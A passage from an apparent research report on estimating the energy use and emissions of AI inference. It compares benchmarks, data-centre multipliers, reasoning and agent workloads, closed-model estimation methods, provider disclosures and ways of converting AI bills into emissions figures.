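The three factors multiply to 1.98, so the facility uses about twice the energy that the chips' sensors record. A 300-token answer takes 129 joules at the chips and 255 at the facility. The multiplier ranges from 1.64, with every factor at its lowest, to 3.27, with every factor at its highest. Chung and colleagues cite estimates that accelerators take 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, which would put the multiplier between 1.4 and 2.

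The host uplift of 1.50 comes mainly from Latif and colleagues (2025), who measured the power draw of a server with eight H100 chips at the rack. While training a model, the server drew 7.92 kilowatts and the chips ran at 93% of their combined rating of 5.6 kilowatts, a server-to-chip power ratio of 1.52. The ratio was 1.51 in a stress test of both chips and processors, and 1.42 in a test of the chips alone. None of these workloads was inference, which often leaves the chips below full power, so the rest of the server could account for a larger share of the total.

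The idle uplift depends on how busy the servers are. If U is the share of time that an accelerator is serving, and p is its idle power as a fraction of its serving power, then:

Idle uplift = 1 + p × (1 − U) ÷ U

With U at 75% and p at 0.30, this gives 1.10, the same value that Google's measurement of its own fleet implies. No provider publishes p, so 0.30 is an assumption, but it is plausible because Latif and colleagues' server drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle, 23% of its power in training. A company's private server might be busy only 10% of the time. Its idle uplift would then be 3.7, and the whole chain would multiply the accelerators' energy by 6.7 instead of 1.98.

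Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft publish fleet-average PUEs of 1.09, 1.14 and 1.17. Llopis-Garcia chose a slightly higher value, 1.20, to allow for models served in less efficient buildings. Gamazaychikov and colleagues use the same host and idle uplifts but a PUE of 1.45, which raises the multiplier to 2.39.

An estimator should apply factors only for what the original measurement left out. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) lists the places where researchers can measure power: sensors in the GPU, sensors for the processor and memory, a controller on the server's main board, the rack's power supply, and the building's main meter. Rack and building readings cover more of the total but are harder to assign to one model. A rack reading already includes the host's share, so multiplying it by 1.50 to account for the host would overstate the energy by half.

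Luo and colleagues used sensors to measure the power of their chips, processors and memory ten times a second, and measured the power of the whole server once a second. They subtracted the components' power from the server's total to find how much the fans, power supplies and other parts used.

### How the main benchmarks work

The figure of 0.4285 joules comes from ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that Chung and colleagues run at the University of Michigan. It sends requests from public collections, such as chatbot conversations and graduate-level science questions, to vLLM, a widely used serving program. The researchers repeat each test with different batch limits and numbers of chips. They count only the energy the chips use while the batch is full, which they call the "steady state", and divide it by the number of tokens generated in that period.

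ML.ENERGY measures energy at a steady state, which resembles a busy commercial server more closely than a single-request test does. But it counts only GPU energy and doesn't cover quiet hours, when the batch is half empty. It also publishes one energy value for each configuration, without showing how much repeated runs vary.

AI Energy Score, a project led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce, ranks models by GPU energy per 1,000 queries. According to AI World's *How output length shapes AI’s energy footprint* (2025), the benchmark's tasks include text generation, summarisation, image captioning and image generation. It leaves out the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling. It always processes one query at a time (a batch size of one). Chung and colleagues criticise this because it leaves the chip underused and inflates the result. A fixed batch size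 makes models easier to compare, and a batch of one suits a person running a model alone at home, but it is a poor basis for estimating the energy of a hosted model with thousands of simultaneous users.

Measurements of the whole server are less common. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on servers with four H100 chips each. It recorded the power of the GPUs, processors, memory and whole server, and matched each reading to prefill or decode. GPUs typically used over 60% of the energy and fans only a few percent.

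A GPU share above 60% means a host uplift below 1.67. Llopis-Garcia read values of about 1.2 to 1.3 from the study's charts, below the range given above. The central 1.50 may therefore be somewhat too high or too low.

Niu and colleagues also found that Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters used 7.3 times as much energy per token as the version with 1 billion. They describe energy as rising faster than the number of parameters, but in their figures it rose more slowly, since the number of parameters increased 70-fold.

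Niu and colleagues' results for the largest model are a weaker guide to commercial service. In the heaviest test, Llama 3 405B generated only about 48 to 63 tokens a second. Llopis-Garcia's averages of ML.ENERGY measurements for other very large models correspond to about 2,600 tokens a second on eight H100 chips. Those models differ in design, but the gap is so wide that the percentage savings Niu and colleagues found are probably more useful than their figures for joules per token.

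### Chips, batches and number formats

A benchmark on an older chip may overstate the energy use of a service that runs on newer ones. When Chung and colleagues compared Nvidia's B200 with the older H100 at the same latency limits, the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons. The median saving was 35%, but results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The H100 sometimes used less energy when each token had to appear quickly, because several H100s sharing the work could meet the limit with a larger batch than one B200 could.

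The number of chips matters for the same reason. After loading the 120-billion-parameter GPT OSS model, one H100 has only enough memory left to handle 64 requests at a time. Two H100s can handle 2,048, and the lowest energy per token that Chung and colleagues achieved was 68% lower with two. A test on the smallest machine that can hold a model may therefore overstate the energy a large host uses per token. Where memory isn't the limit, adding chips usually increases the energy per token.

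Providers also have to trade energy against speed. For the figure in the correction chain, Llopis-Garcia took each model's most efficient configuration that still gave every user at least 20 tokens a second. A provider trying to cut costs would choose something similar, but it can't keep its batches full at all hours. When Llopis-Garcia averaged every configuration that met the minimum speed, facility energy for a mid-sized model rose from 0.236 to 0.679 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens, a factor of 2.9. That average includes configurations that no sensible operator would use, so it is better treated as a high estimate than a typical one. Very light traffic can have a larger effect, as the twentyfold difference in the OLMo test showed.

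Models can also run with less precise numbers. The usual format in these tests, BF16, stores each parameter in 16 bits. FP8 uses eight, so it needs half the memory, but it also requires extra conversion steps, which outweigh the saving when batches are small. The next table gives Chung and colleagues' comparisons of the two formats for the same models and tasks.

| Batch size | FP8 used less energy in | Median change with FP8 |
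|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0 of 7 comparisons | +30% |
| 17 to 64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65 to 256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

Niu and colleagues found a larger saving, about 30%, for Llama 3 405B. An estimator who knows that a host uses FP8 can reasonably reduce a BF16 figure if the host is busy. For a private server with a few users, the same reduction could adjust the figure in the wrong direction.

### Longer prompts and cached text

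Benchmark prompts tend to be short. In ML.ENERGY's chat test, the median run had 1.06 input tokens for each output token. Llopis-Garcia found that requests on OpenRouter, which passes them to many companies' models, averaged 21,162 input tokens and 555 output tokens in the month to October 2026, or 38 to one. When Niu and colleagues lengthened prompts from about 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, Llama 3 70B's energy use per token roughly tripled. The increase was smaller for smaller models.

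Caching offsets part of this, but an estimator can easily subtract the saving twice. The ML.ENERGY benchmark resends the whole conversation with every turn, and in most of its runs the server already had much of it in memory. Llopis-Garcia found from the run files that, where caching was on, the cache supplied a median of 62% of the prompt tokens. A further discount for caching is justified only if the real service reuses more text than the benchmark did.

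### Reasoning

In December 2025, AI Energy Score added reasoning models to its rankings. Metz and Bass (2025), in *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff*, reported that the reasoning models used on average 30 times as much energy to answer 1,000 prompts as models without reasoning or with it switched off. A version published a day earlier under the same title (Bloomberg, 2025) gave a factor of 100. The lower figure is the better one to use because Llopis-Garcia also cites about 30 from the project's own account.

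Chung and colleagues found a similar difference, 25-fold, with averages of 184 joules for a chat response and 4,625 for a reasoning response. The difference reflects smaller batches as well as longer answers. However, the reasoning models were tested on hard science questions and the others on chat prompts, so the questions may account for part of it.

AI Energy Score runs one request at a time, so long answers can't reduce its batch size. Its factor of 30 presumably comes almost entirely from the extra tokens. The same prompts might produce an even larger factor on a busy server, where long answers can also reduce the number of requests processed together.

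A model can also reason with more or less effort. Llopis-Garcia cites an outside estimate by Jegham and colleagues (2025) that GPT-5 used 2.33 watt-hours for a medium-length query at its lowest reasoning effort and 17.15 at high effort, more than seven times as much.

A service's average energy per response depends as much on the share of responses that use reasoning as on how much more energy those responses take. In Anthropic's data from early 2025, about 5% of Claude.ai conversations used reasoning. If 5% of responses take 25 times the energy of the rest, the average response takes 2.2 times as much as one without reasoning. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 24% of paying ChatGPT Plus users used reasoning models each day. If 24% of responses used reasoning, the multiple would be 6.8, but Altman's figure counts users, not responses. Both figures are now old.

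According to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, energy per token can fall while the energy of the whole request rises, because a longer answer spreads the request's fixed energy use over more tokens. A developer that reports only energy per token could therefore show an improvement after releasing a model that uses more electricity for every question.

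### Agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by reading files, editing code and running tests. One instruction from a person can trigger dozens of requests, and each request usually resends the whole session up to that point. In Llopis-Garcia's example of a coding agent, one request has 84,600 input tokens, 91% of which come from the cache, and only 400 output tokens.

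By Llopis-Garcia's method, this request uses an estimated 1.15 watt-hours of facility energy on a mid-sized model, compared with 0.099 for an ordinary chat exchange of 928 input and 282 output tokens. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent costs an average of about $13 per developer per day of use. At the list prices of Anthropic's mid-priced models, that buys about 276 of the 1.15 watt-hour requests, which together use 0.32 kWh, as much as about 3,200 chat exchanges.

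This estimate depends heavily on the energy of a cached token, and nobody has published a measurement of it. Llopis-Garcia assumes that a cached token uses 5% of the energy of an output token, with a range of 2 to 10%. Changing only that assumption gives estimates from about 0.7 to 1.8 watt-hours for the request. If none of the input came from the cache, the estimate would be about 4.5 watt-hours. The share of input that came from the cache is based on one documented session, so it may not be typical.

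A chat benchmark could therefore give a good figure for energy per token and still lead to a wrong estimate for an agent, if the estimator counts the instructions people type instead of the requests the agent makes. The number of requests has to come from the agent's logs or the bill.

### Video generation

Text benchmarks can't be used to estimate the energy of generating video. In Chung and colleagues' tests on B200 chips, generating one video took between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules, the energy of 140 to 6,300 average chat responses. The HunyuanVideo model used the most, 0.32 kWh at the GPU for a 129-frame clip, which lasts about five seconds at 24 frames a second.

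The image and video models tested start from random noise and remove it over many steps, working on the whole image or clip at once. Their energy use depends on the number of steps, the resolution and the number of frames, which can matter more than model size. CogVideoX, with 5 billion parameters, used more energy than the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, largely because its video had a higher resolution. Newer hardware also helped less than it did with text, as the B200's median energy saving over the H100 was only 4%.

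Video generation has no output tokens to count, so a customer would need to know the settings of every clip, including discarded ones. Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), funded by the BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify, says that a lack of data makes emissions from generative AI hard to quantify. It examines video through a sensitivity analysis and a case study of visual effects. It also notes that a film company may use a model through an intermediary, such as Leonardo for Google's Veo, and so have no direct contract with the company that runs the servers.

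Chung and colleagues found that video input raised the energy per output token by a factor of 1.3 to 15. The server's CPU has to prepare the frames first, and the GPU may have to wait. Measuring only the GPU misses the energy used in that preparation, so the host uplift for text is probably too low for video.

### Do the errors cancel?

The table shows the effect of applying a benchmark's GPU figure directly to a hosted model. The single-request row uses the H100 tests in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*.

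| What the estimator ignores | Effect on the estimate | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the server, idle machines and cooling | Too low | Service uses about 2 times as much |
| Service has emptier batches than the benchmark | Too low | 2 to 3 times as much, or more with light traffic |
| Users have switched from chat to reasoning | Too low | About 25 to 30 times as much per response |
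| Benchmark handles one request at a time | Too high | Benchmark uses 2.9 to 18.5 times as much per token |
| Service has B200 chips, benchmark had H100 | Usually too high | Service uses a median of 35% less |
| Service uses FP8 in large batches, benchmark used BF16 | Usually too high | Service uses about 11 to 30% less |

Some of these errors can cancel by luck. Suppose an estimator takes ML.ENERGY's lowest figure for a mid-sized model on an H100, and the real service runs equally full batches on B200 chips in FP8. The chain's 1.98, reduced by 35% for the chips and 11% for the number format, leaves a factor of 1.15, so the estimate is only slightly low. But if the service is no more efficient than the average configuration that meets the speed limit, it uses 3.3 times the estimate. (Multiplying the savings is itself approximate, because researchers measured them separately.)

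Whether AI Energy Score overstates or understates real energy use depends on who runs the model. The score is based on single requests, which took on average 6.6 times the energy per token of a normal load. This outweighs the factor of 1.98 that the score leaves out, so the score would overstate a busy host's energy about threefold. A private server that runs one request at a time gains nothing from batching, and the score leaves out its processor, cooling and long idle hours. If that server is busy a tenth of the time, the true figure is nearly seven times the score.

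Llopis-Garcia applied the chain to benchmark figures and compared the results with other published estimates of energy per query. For mid-sized models, the other estimates were 2.4 to 7.2 times as high, so the errors probably don't cancel and the benchmark figure is more likely too low. For the largest models, the other estimates were 0.65 to 1.57 times the benchmark figure. This closer match is reassuring, but several of the published estimates don't state how many tokens they cover, and Llopis-Garcia had no metered data from a commercial service running the same models.

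## How can the footprint of a closed model be estimated from outside?

A serving benchmark needs a copy of the model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their main commercial models. An outsider can send such a model a prompt, time the answer and count the tokens, but can't measure the server's electricity use. The providers also don't disclose how many parameters the model has, which chips it runs on, how large the batches are, or which data centre handled the request.

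Boris Gamazaychikov, one of the leaders of AI Energy Score, called closed providers "a total black box". Masley, in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, replied that a lot is known about the machines OpenAI uses. Both are partly right, because the power of a server with eight H100 chips is public, but the number of requests sharing that power at any moment is not.

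The simplest method is to measure an open model and use it as a stand-in for the closed one. According to the software developer Willison, reporters at MIT Technology Review did this with Llama models after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google declined to give them useful numbers. Others have tried to infer the properties of the closed models themselves.

### Assumed size, chip use and answer length

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) used no measurements of the service at all. The research group assumed a number of parameters for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, an answer of 500 tokens, and the fraction of the chip's maximum speed that the server achieves. The calculation runs roughly as follows, here with round numbers chosen for illustration. A model needs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so with 100 billion active parameters:

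Operations = 2 × 100 billion × 500 tokens = 100 trillion

Time = 100 trillion ÷ (1,000 trillion per second × 10%) = 1 second

Energy = 1 second × 1 kilowatt = 1,000 joules, or 0.28 Wh

The kilowatt is the power for one chip, including its share of the server and cooling. Epoch AI's own result was roughly 0.3 Wh, a tenth of the 3 Wh commonly quoted at the time.

Doubling the assumed model size or answer length doubles the estimate, while doubling the assumed chip utilization halves it. Utilization is the hardest of these assumptions to defend because it depends mainly on batch size, so choosing 10% amounts to guessing the batch size.

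Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (2026), modelled a distribution of energy per query instead of a single case. For models with more than 200 billion parameters running on H100 servers, with 500 input tokens and a median of 300 output tokens, they estimated 0.31 Wh per query. They argue that public estimates often overlook how efficiently large systems run. The paper comes from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, but the figure is still a modelled estimate rather than a measurement.

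Such estimates vary widely. Boettiger, who compares the emissions of commercial and other AI services, cites a bottom-up analysis of the same class of models and chips that found a median of 0.34 Wh, with the middle half of results between 0.18 and 0.67 Wh.

### EcoLogits and a range of sizes

EcoLogits is an open-source library that programmers add to their software to estimate the footprint of each request it sends to a hosted model. For a closed model, it takes the lowest and highest plausible numbers of parameters, converts each to energy per output token, and multiplies by the number of tokens in the answer. It then adds energy for the rest of the server and a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and gives the user a minimum and a maximum estimate.

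Llopis-Garcia says the range comes only from uncertainty about parameters. It would not cover a provider whose batches are much emptier than those in the underlying tests, and it would miss the true value if the guessed sizes were wrong.

EcoLogits also counts only output tokens. Since November 2025, it has taken its energy per token from ML.ENERGY, the same benchmark that Llopis-Garcia uses, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of counting input. Including input and cached tokens at Llopis-Garcia's weights raises the energy estimate for an ordinary chat exchange to about 1.5 times the output-only figure. For Llopis-Garcia's example of a coding agent's request, the factor is 12. Counting only output is therefore tolerable for chat but badly understates the energy used by agents, even if the weight for cached tokens is quite inaccurate.

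### Inferring energy from speed

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, used something an outsider can observe: how fast a hosted model answers. They took public speed tests of 30 models and estimated the energy of each query in four steps:

1. Add the wait before the first token to the time the model takes to generate the rest of the answer.
2. Assign the model a number of chips by its size. Flagship models of undisclosed size get a whole server of eight.
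3. Estimate the server's power, and divide it by eight on the assumption that eight requests share the server.
4. Multiply the power by the time and by the data centre's PUE.

The GPT-4o estimate is based on an H100 server rated at 10.2 kilowatts, of which the chips account for 5.6. With the chips at about half their rated power and the other parts at exactly half, the server draws about 5.2 kilowatts. One request's share is an eighth of that, 0.65 kilowatts, or 0.73 kilowatts after multiplying by Microsoft's PUE of 1.12. The published result for a short query (100 input and 300 output tokens) is 0.42 Wh, so the query must have lasted about two seconds.

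| Model | Short query (100 in, 300 out) | Long query (10,000 in, 1,500 out) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.10 Wh | 0.45 Wh |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 Wh | 1.79 Wh |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.84 Wh | 5.52 Wh |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 3.49 Wh | 17.0 Wh |
| o3 | 7.03 Wh | 39.2 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 Wh | 33.6 Wh |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures can't be applied to current ones. The estimate captures reasoning mostly through the longer wait before the visible answer. This probably explains why DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, used nearly as much energy for a short query as for a long one.

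The assumed batch size of eight requests affects the estimate more than anything else in the method. Jegham and colleagues found that for GPT-4o, raising the batch size from four to eight cut the energy per query by about 45%, and raising it from eight to sixteen cut it by another 43%. A short query would therefore take about 0.76 Wh at a batch size of four and 0.24 Wh at sixteen. Both values fall outside the published range of 0.42 ± 0.13 Wh because that margin leaves out the uncertainty about batch size.

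They chose a batch size of eight because providers keep the wait for the first token under a second, and in earlier studies waits that short went with batches of 4 to 16. Llopis-Garcia's figures come from tests with batch limits of 128 to 512 that still gave each user at least 20 tokens a second. GPT-4o's speed is some evidence for the smaller batch size, because 300 tokens in two seconds is about seven times that minimum and very full batches usually make each answer slower.

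Assuming a fixed batch size produces a high energy estimate for every slow answer. But a service may be slow because many requests share each server, which lowers the energy per request. The estimate can therefore be higher for one service than for another even when the first uses less energy per request.

GPT-4o mini is smaller than GPT-4o, but it generated tokens 60% more slowly on OpenAI's own service. Jegham and colleagues concluded that OpenAI ran it on older A100 chips, and that it therefore used about 18% more energy than GPT-4o on long queries. They supported this by statistically comparing OpenAI's service with Microsoft's faster one, which they assumed ran GPT-4o mini on H100s. For answers of 1,000 tokens or more, the two services differed significantly whether the researchers assumed OpenAI used A100s or H100s. The test therefore confirms that OpenAI's service was slower, but it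 can't identify the chip, and larger batches would also explain the slower speed.

Jegham and colleagues also estimated GPT-4o's total footprint for 2025 at 391 to 463 gigawatt-hours and 138,000 to 163,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. They multiplied the energy per query by the number of queries, which they put at 772 billion for the year by starting from 700 million a day and assuming rapid growth. Without the growth, there would have been about 256 billion queries, so two thirds of the estimated footprint depends on a forecast of demand.

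### Matching closed models to measured ones

In September 2026, the Sustainable AI Group, a consulting firm, released CLEER, short for Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range. It combines speed tests of closed models with energy measurements of open ones. The firm first ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on different hardware and with different batch sizes. It then compared each closed model's speed with the open models' speeds.

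According to Llopis-Garcia, CLEER picks the five measured models closest to the closed one. It uses the closed model's published speed and waiting time to estimate the batch size that would produce them, then reads the energy off the measured curves at that batch size, which gives a range. This improves on assuming a batch of eight for every model, because it allows for a service being slow due to either a heavy model or a crowded server.

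Estimating a closed model's footprint by comparing it with an open model assumes that models which behave alike from outside use similar amounts of energy. But a closed model could match an open one's speed because it is smaller, or because it is larger and runs with better software or on more chips. Its electricity use could be quite different in each case.

The matching doesn't work at all for Gemini, because Google runs it on its own chips (TPUs), whose energy use outsiders can't measure directly. CLEER instead starts from the accelerator energy Google has published and adjusts it for the observed speed of each Gemini model. More generally, the Sustainable AI Group calibrates its estimates against providers' disclosures. This is sensible, but it means that agreement between CLEER and those disclosures isn't independent evidence for either.

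The main results are comparisons between models:

- For the same task, the choice of model changed the estimated energy by a factor of more than 30.
- The most capable tier of a provider's models used nearly four times as much as the light, fast tier.
- A typical agentic session used 27 times as much as a typical chat session with the same model.
- In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper of two models had the higher estimated energy.
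- Newer models were not noticeably more efficient than older ones.

The result about prices casts some doubt on Llopis-Garcia's method, which uses price to assign closed models of unknown size to a small, mid-sized or frontier class. By CLEER's estimates, price is a correct guide more often than not, but it is a poor basis for ranking two particular models.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so its estimates don't reflect that some models write longer answers than others. By default, it also assumes that a gas plant beside the data centre supplies the electricity, at 0.64 kg of carbon emissions per kWh. Users can change this figure, which is about a third above the world average in Llopis-Garcia's data.

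### What providers have measured

Elsworth and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used by the machines that serve Google's Gemini apps. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh: 0.14 for the accelerators, 0.06 for the servers' processors and memory, 0.02 for idle machines, and 0.02 for cooling and other overheads. Google estimated that this prompt emitted 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water.

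Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the median prompt is the best evidence about any closed service, because it includes the actual batching, chips and idle capacity that outsiders have to guess. But Google did not publish the number of tokens in that prompt or how energy use divides among the models behind its apps, so the figure could describe a short answer from a large model or a long answer from a small one.

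Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would also underestimate the total, because a few long prompts pull the mean above the median. In the public chat records that Llopis-Garcia used, the mean exchange was 1.46 times the median, with input tokens given their lower weight. If Gemini's prompts were similarly uneven, the mean would be about 0.35 Wh.

OpenAI has disclosed less. In a June 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, but he gave no method. Experts interviewed for Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* objected that nobody outside the company knows what an average query is, and Sasha Luccioni said that a rigorous answer would be a range. The figure may or may not include image generation or long reasoning.

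Mistral AI's figure of 1.14 grams for a 400-token answer, which excludes training, comes from a life-cycle assessment of its Large 2 model made with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME. Mistral AI also reported 45 millilitres of water for the same answer. This is the broadest of the three disclosures because a life-cycle assessment covers more than electricity, including the making of the servers. However, it is also the hardest to check because Mistral AI gave neither the length of the prompt nor the energy used.

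Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025) concluded that readers can't compare these three disclosures. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* agrees that they differ in boundary, workload and unit. Llopis-Garcia found that, as of October 2026, no major provider published its energy per token. At the end of that month, Adolf's *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures from Google and Altman. The services have changed models several times since those figures were published.

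### The energy figures on one footing

The published energy figures look close, at 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. Llopis-Garcia compared them with the token method's estimates for the same number of tokens. Where a provider had not disclosed the number of tokens, Llopis-Garcia used both an ordinary chat exchange and a short query for the comparison.

| Published figure | Energy | Input and output tokens | Multiple of mid-class energy | Multiple of frontier-class energy |
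|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, inferred from speed | 0.42 Wh | 100 and 300 | 7.23 | – |
| Models above 200 billion parameters | 0.31 Wh | 500 and 300 | – | 1.05 |
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 928 and 282 (assumed) | 2.43 | 0.65 |
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 100 and 300 (assumed) | 4.13 | 1.11 |
| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | 928 and 282 (assumed) | 3.45 | 0.93 |
| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | 100 and 300 (assumed) | 5.85 | 1.57 |

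The dashes mark comparisons with the wrong class of model. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh fits the same pattern. It is about 3.4 times the 0.088 Wh that the method gives for a mid-class model with 500 output tokens and no input.

The published energy figures are close partly by luck. Per query, the highest is only 1.75 times the lowest, but the GPT-4o estimate covers a short query, and the Gemini prompt may have been much longer. Per 1,000 tokens, with input tokens weighted less than output tokens, the figures range from 0.57 to 1.70 Wh, a factor of three.

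Differences in boundaries explain little of the gap between these figures and the mid-class estimate. Apart from Altman's, whose boundary is unknown, all the published figures include the whole server and the data centre's overheads. Google's overheads multiply the accelerators' energy by 1.71 and Llopis-Garcia's by 1.98, a difference of about 15%. The estimates from Jegham and colleagues and Oviedo and colleagues leave out idle machines, which would add about 10%. Correcting for these differences would raise the published figures and widen the gap.

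Boundaries matter much more in a comparison with a chips-only benchmark, where Google's prompt would count as 0.14 Wh instead of 0.24.

The undisclosed token counts account for a factor of 1.7 in the rows for Google and OpenAI. Most of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about how large the models are and how full the batches are. If Llopis-Garcia's average configuration is used instead of the most efficient one, the published figures are 0.84 to 2.51 times the mid-class energy and 0.27 to 0.65 times the frontier-class energy.

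A figure of 0.3 Wh per query could therefore come from a mid-sized model on servers of ordinary efficiency or a very large model on servers that are nearly as efficient as possible. An outsider who sees only the energy per query can't tell which is true, and the difference matters when the customer switches models or sends longer prompts.

Llopis-Garcia, for example, puts GPT-4o in the middle class because of its price. By that standard, the estimate from the model's speed is 7.2 times too high, but it is only 1.9 times too high if GPT-4o belongs in the frontier class.

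### Carbon and water

Carbon figures vary far more than energy figures, from Google's 0.03 grams to Mistral AI's 1.14 grams. This is partly because Google calculates its electricity emissions from the power contracts it has bought. At Llopis-Garcia's world-average carbon intensity, Google's 0.24 Wh would cause about 0.12 grams, four times what Google reports.

Mistral AI's figure of 1.14 grams is much harder to explain. Llopis-Garcia calculates that it is 4.7 to 8.3 times the frontier-class estimate on a world-average grid, but notes that Mistral AI assumed French electricity, which has about a ninth of the world-average carbon intensity. On the French grid, the token method gives 0.02 to 0.033 grams for the answer, so Mistral AI's figure is roughly 35 to 60 times as high. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity, the answer would have used about 21 Wh.

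Some of this must come from the assessment's broader boundary, which includes hardware. Lightly used servers could also contribute, because each answer would then be assigned a larger share of the servers' electricity use and manufacturing footprint. Without an energy figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor contributes.

Most of the difference between Google's water figure and outside estimates comes from which water is counted. Jegham and colleagues' inputs give about 1.4 millilitres for a short GPT-4o query, more than five times Google's 0.26 for a Gemini prompt. Google counted the water that cools its data centres but not the water that power stations consume. Adding power-station water at the American average of 3.1 litres per kWh raises Google's figure to about 1.0 millilitre, which closes most of the gap. Mistral AI's figure of 45 millilitres is still far above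 both.

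## How does a customer turn a bill into an emissions figure?

A company that pays for a hosted model reports the emissions under Category 1, but its bill is in euros, seats or tokens, not kilowatt-hours. It therefore multiplies the billed quantity by an emission factor, such as kilograms of CO2 equivalent per euro or per million tokens. The result depends heavily on the factor used. For an invented bill of $100,000, worked through below, the usual spending-based calculation gives 13.4 tonnes, while two token-based calculations give 5.4 tonnes and about 0.5 tonnes.

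### Spending times a sector average

Most companies either leave AI out of their accounts or count it by what it cost, according to Llopis-Garcia. The factor comes from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. Combined with the industries' emissions, they give kilograms per euro of sales. EXIOBASE, a common open set of tables, has 0.1181 kg per euro for "computer and related services" in Austria, in 2019 prices. A customer with a 2025 bill first has to remove six years of inflation, which in the euro area means multiplying by 0.814. For a bill of €465:

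Emissions = 465 × 0.814 × 0.1181 = 44.7 kg

That €465 would have bought 120 million tokens from GPT-4o. Llopis-Garcia's own method, which starts from the number of tokens, gives 5.4 kg for them, about an eighth of the spend-based figure. Across the models and regions compared, the spend-based figure ranged from 1.7 times the token-based one (GPT-4o mini on a world-average grid) to 12.3 times (GPT-4o on a grid in the eastern United States).

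Price explains much of that spread. GPT-4o cost about 17 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so a spend-based calculation assigns it 17 times the emissions per token. The token method gives a ratio of 3.4 for an ordinary chat exchange. If a provider halves its prices, its customers' spend-based emissions also halve, although the servers use as much electricity as before. Moving the work from Singapore to Sweden doesn't change the spend-based figure unless the price changes.

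The ratio partly reflects the sector average's wider coverage, not just error. The average includes the provider's offices and staff, along with consultants, web hosts and every other business in the sector, and it dates from before the AI boom. It also isn't a safe upper limit. Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a white paper led by the carbon accounting firm Watershed, use a similar American factor of 0.134 kg per dollar as a last resort. They warn that such factors can be several times too high or too low, for instance when a provider sells below cost.

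### What the customer can count

Llopis-Garcia sorts the data a customer might have into tiers and assigns a tier to each service separately, so one company may use several.

| Data available | Calculation | Typical service |
|---|---|---|
| Spending only | Spending, less inflation, × sector average | Office software with AI built in |
| Messages or active seats | Messages × typical tokens per message, then as for tokens | Chat assistant sold by the seat |
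| Tokens for each model | Tokens × factors for running and training the model | Direct access from the customer's own programs |
| Supplier's carbon figure for this customer | Supplier's figure as it stands | None from a major AI provider that meets the conditions |

A customer that reserves whole accelerators multiplies all the hours in its contract, used or unused, by an emissions factor per hour.

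For a chat assistant, the best source is the product's message count. If there is none, Llopis-Garcia assumes 30 messages a month for each active seat. That number comes from British government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which each licence produced 24 actions a month and 80% of licence holders were active. It may be low for a general chatbot, and a heavy user might send 325 messages a month.

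The customer then converts messages to tokens. The default is 928 input and 282 output tokens per message. The input figure is far more than people type because the provider also bills for standing instructions and for earlier turns that the program resends. In one public collection of conversations, billed input was 6.4 times the length of what users typed. The defaults are medians, so multiplying them by the number of messages in a year understates the total.

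Token counts are better, but a customer can misread them. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed 993 million tokens from one engineer's use of the coding agent Claude Code over ten weeks. Cached input made up 94.8% of them. The interface's "input" field held only 0.017%, because new text that the server stores for later appears in another field. Adding up only "input" and "output" would have counted 0.38% of the tokens. The main log also recorded only the last step of each task the agent passed to a helper, so it missed nine tenths of the helpers' tokens.

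A customer would not need these estimates if the supplier gave its own figure for the whole service and an independent auditor had checked it. *In the Blind* (2026), a study of machine translation, includes a rare example of a supplier's figure. Its service provider reported emissions of 1.18 kg for 66 million GPT-5.5 tokens. That is 18 grams per million, about an eighth of what the token method gives for a flagship model on a world-average grid. Contracts for clean power could explain part of the gap. But all eight experiments in the table fit a single rate of about 17.8 grams per million tokens, so the provider may have multiplied the token count by a fixed factor.

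### Effective tokens

A customer can't multiply all its tokens by one energy figure, because reading a token takes less energy than writing one. Llopis-Garcia converts them into "effective tokens", which stand for an equivalent amount of output:

Effective tokens = (output + 0.30 × uncached input + 0.05 × cached input) ÷ 1.339

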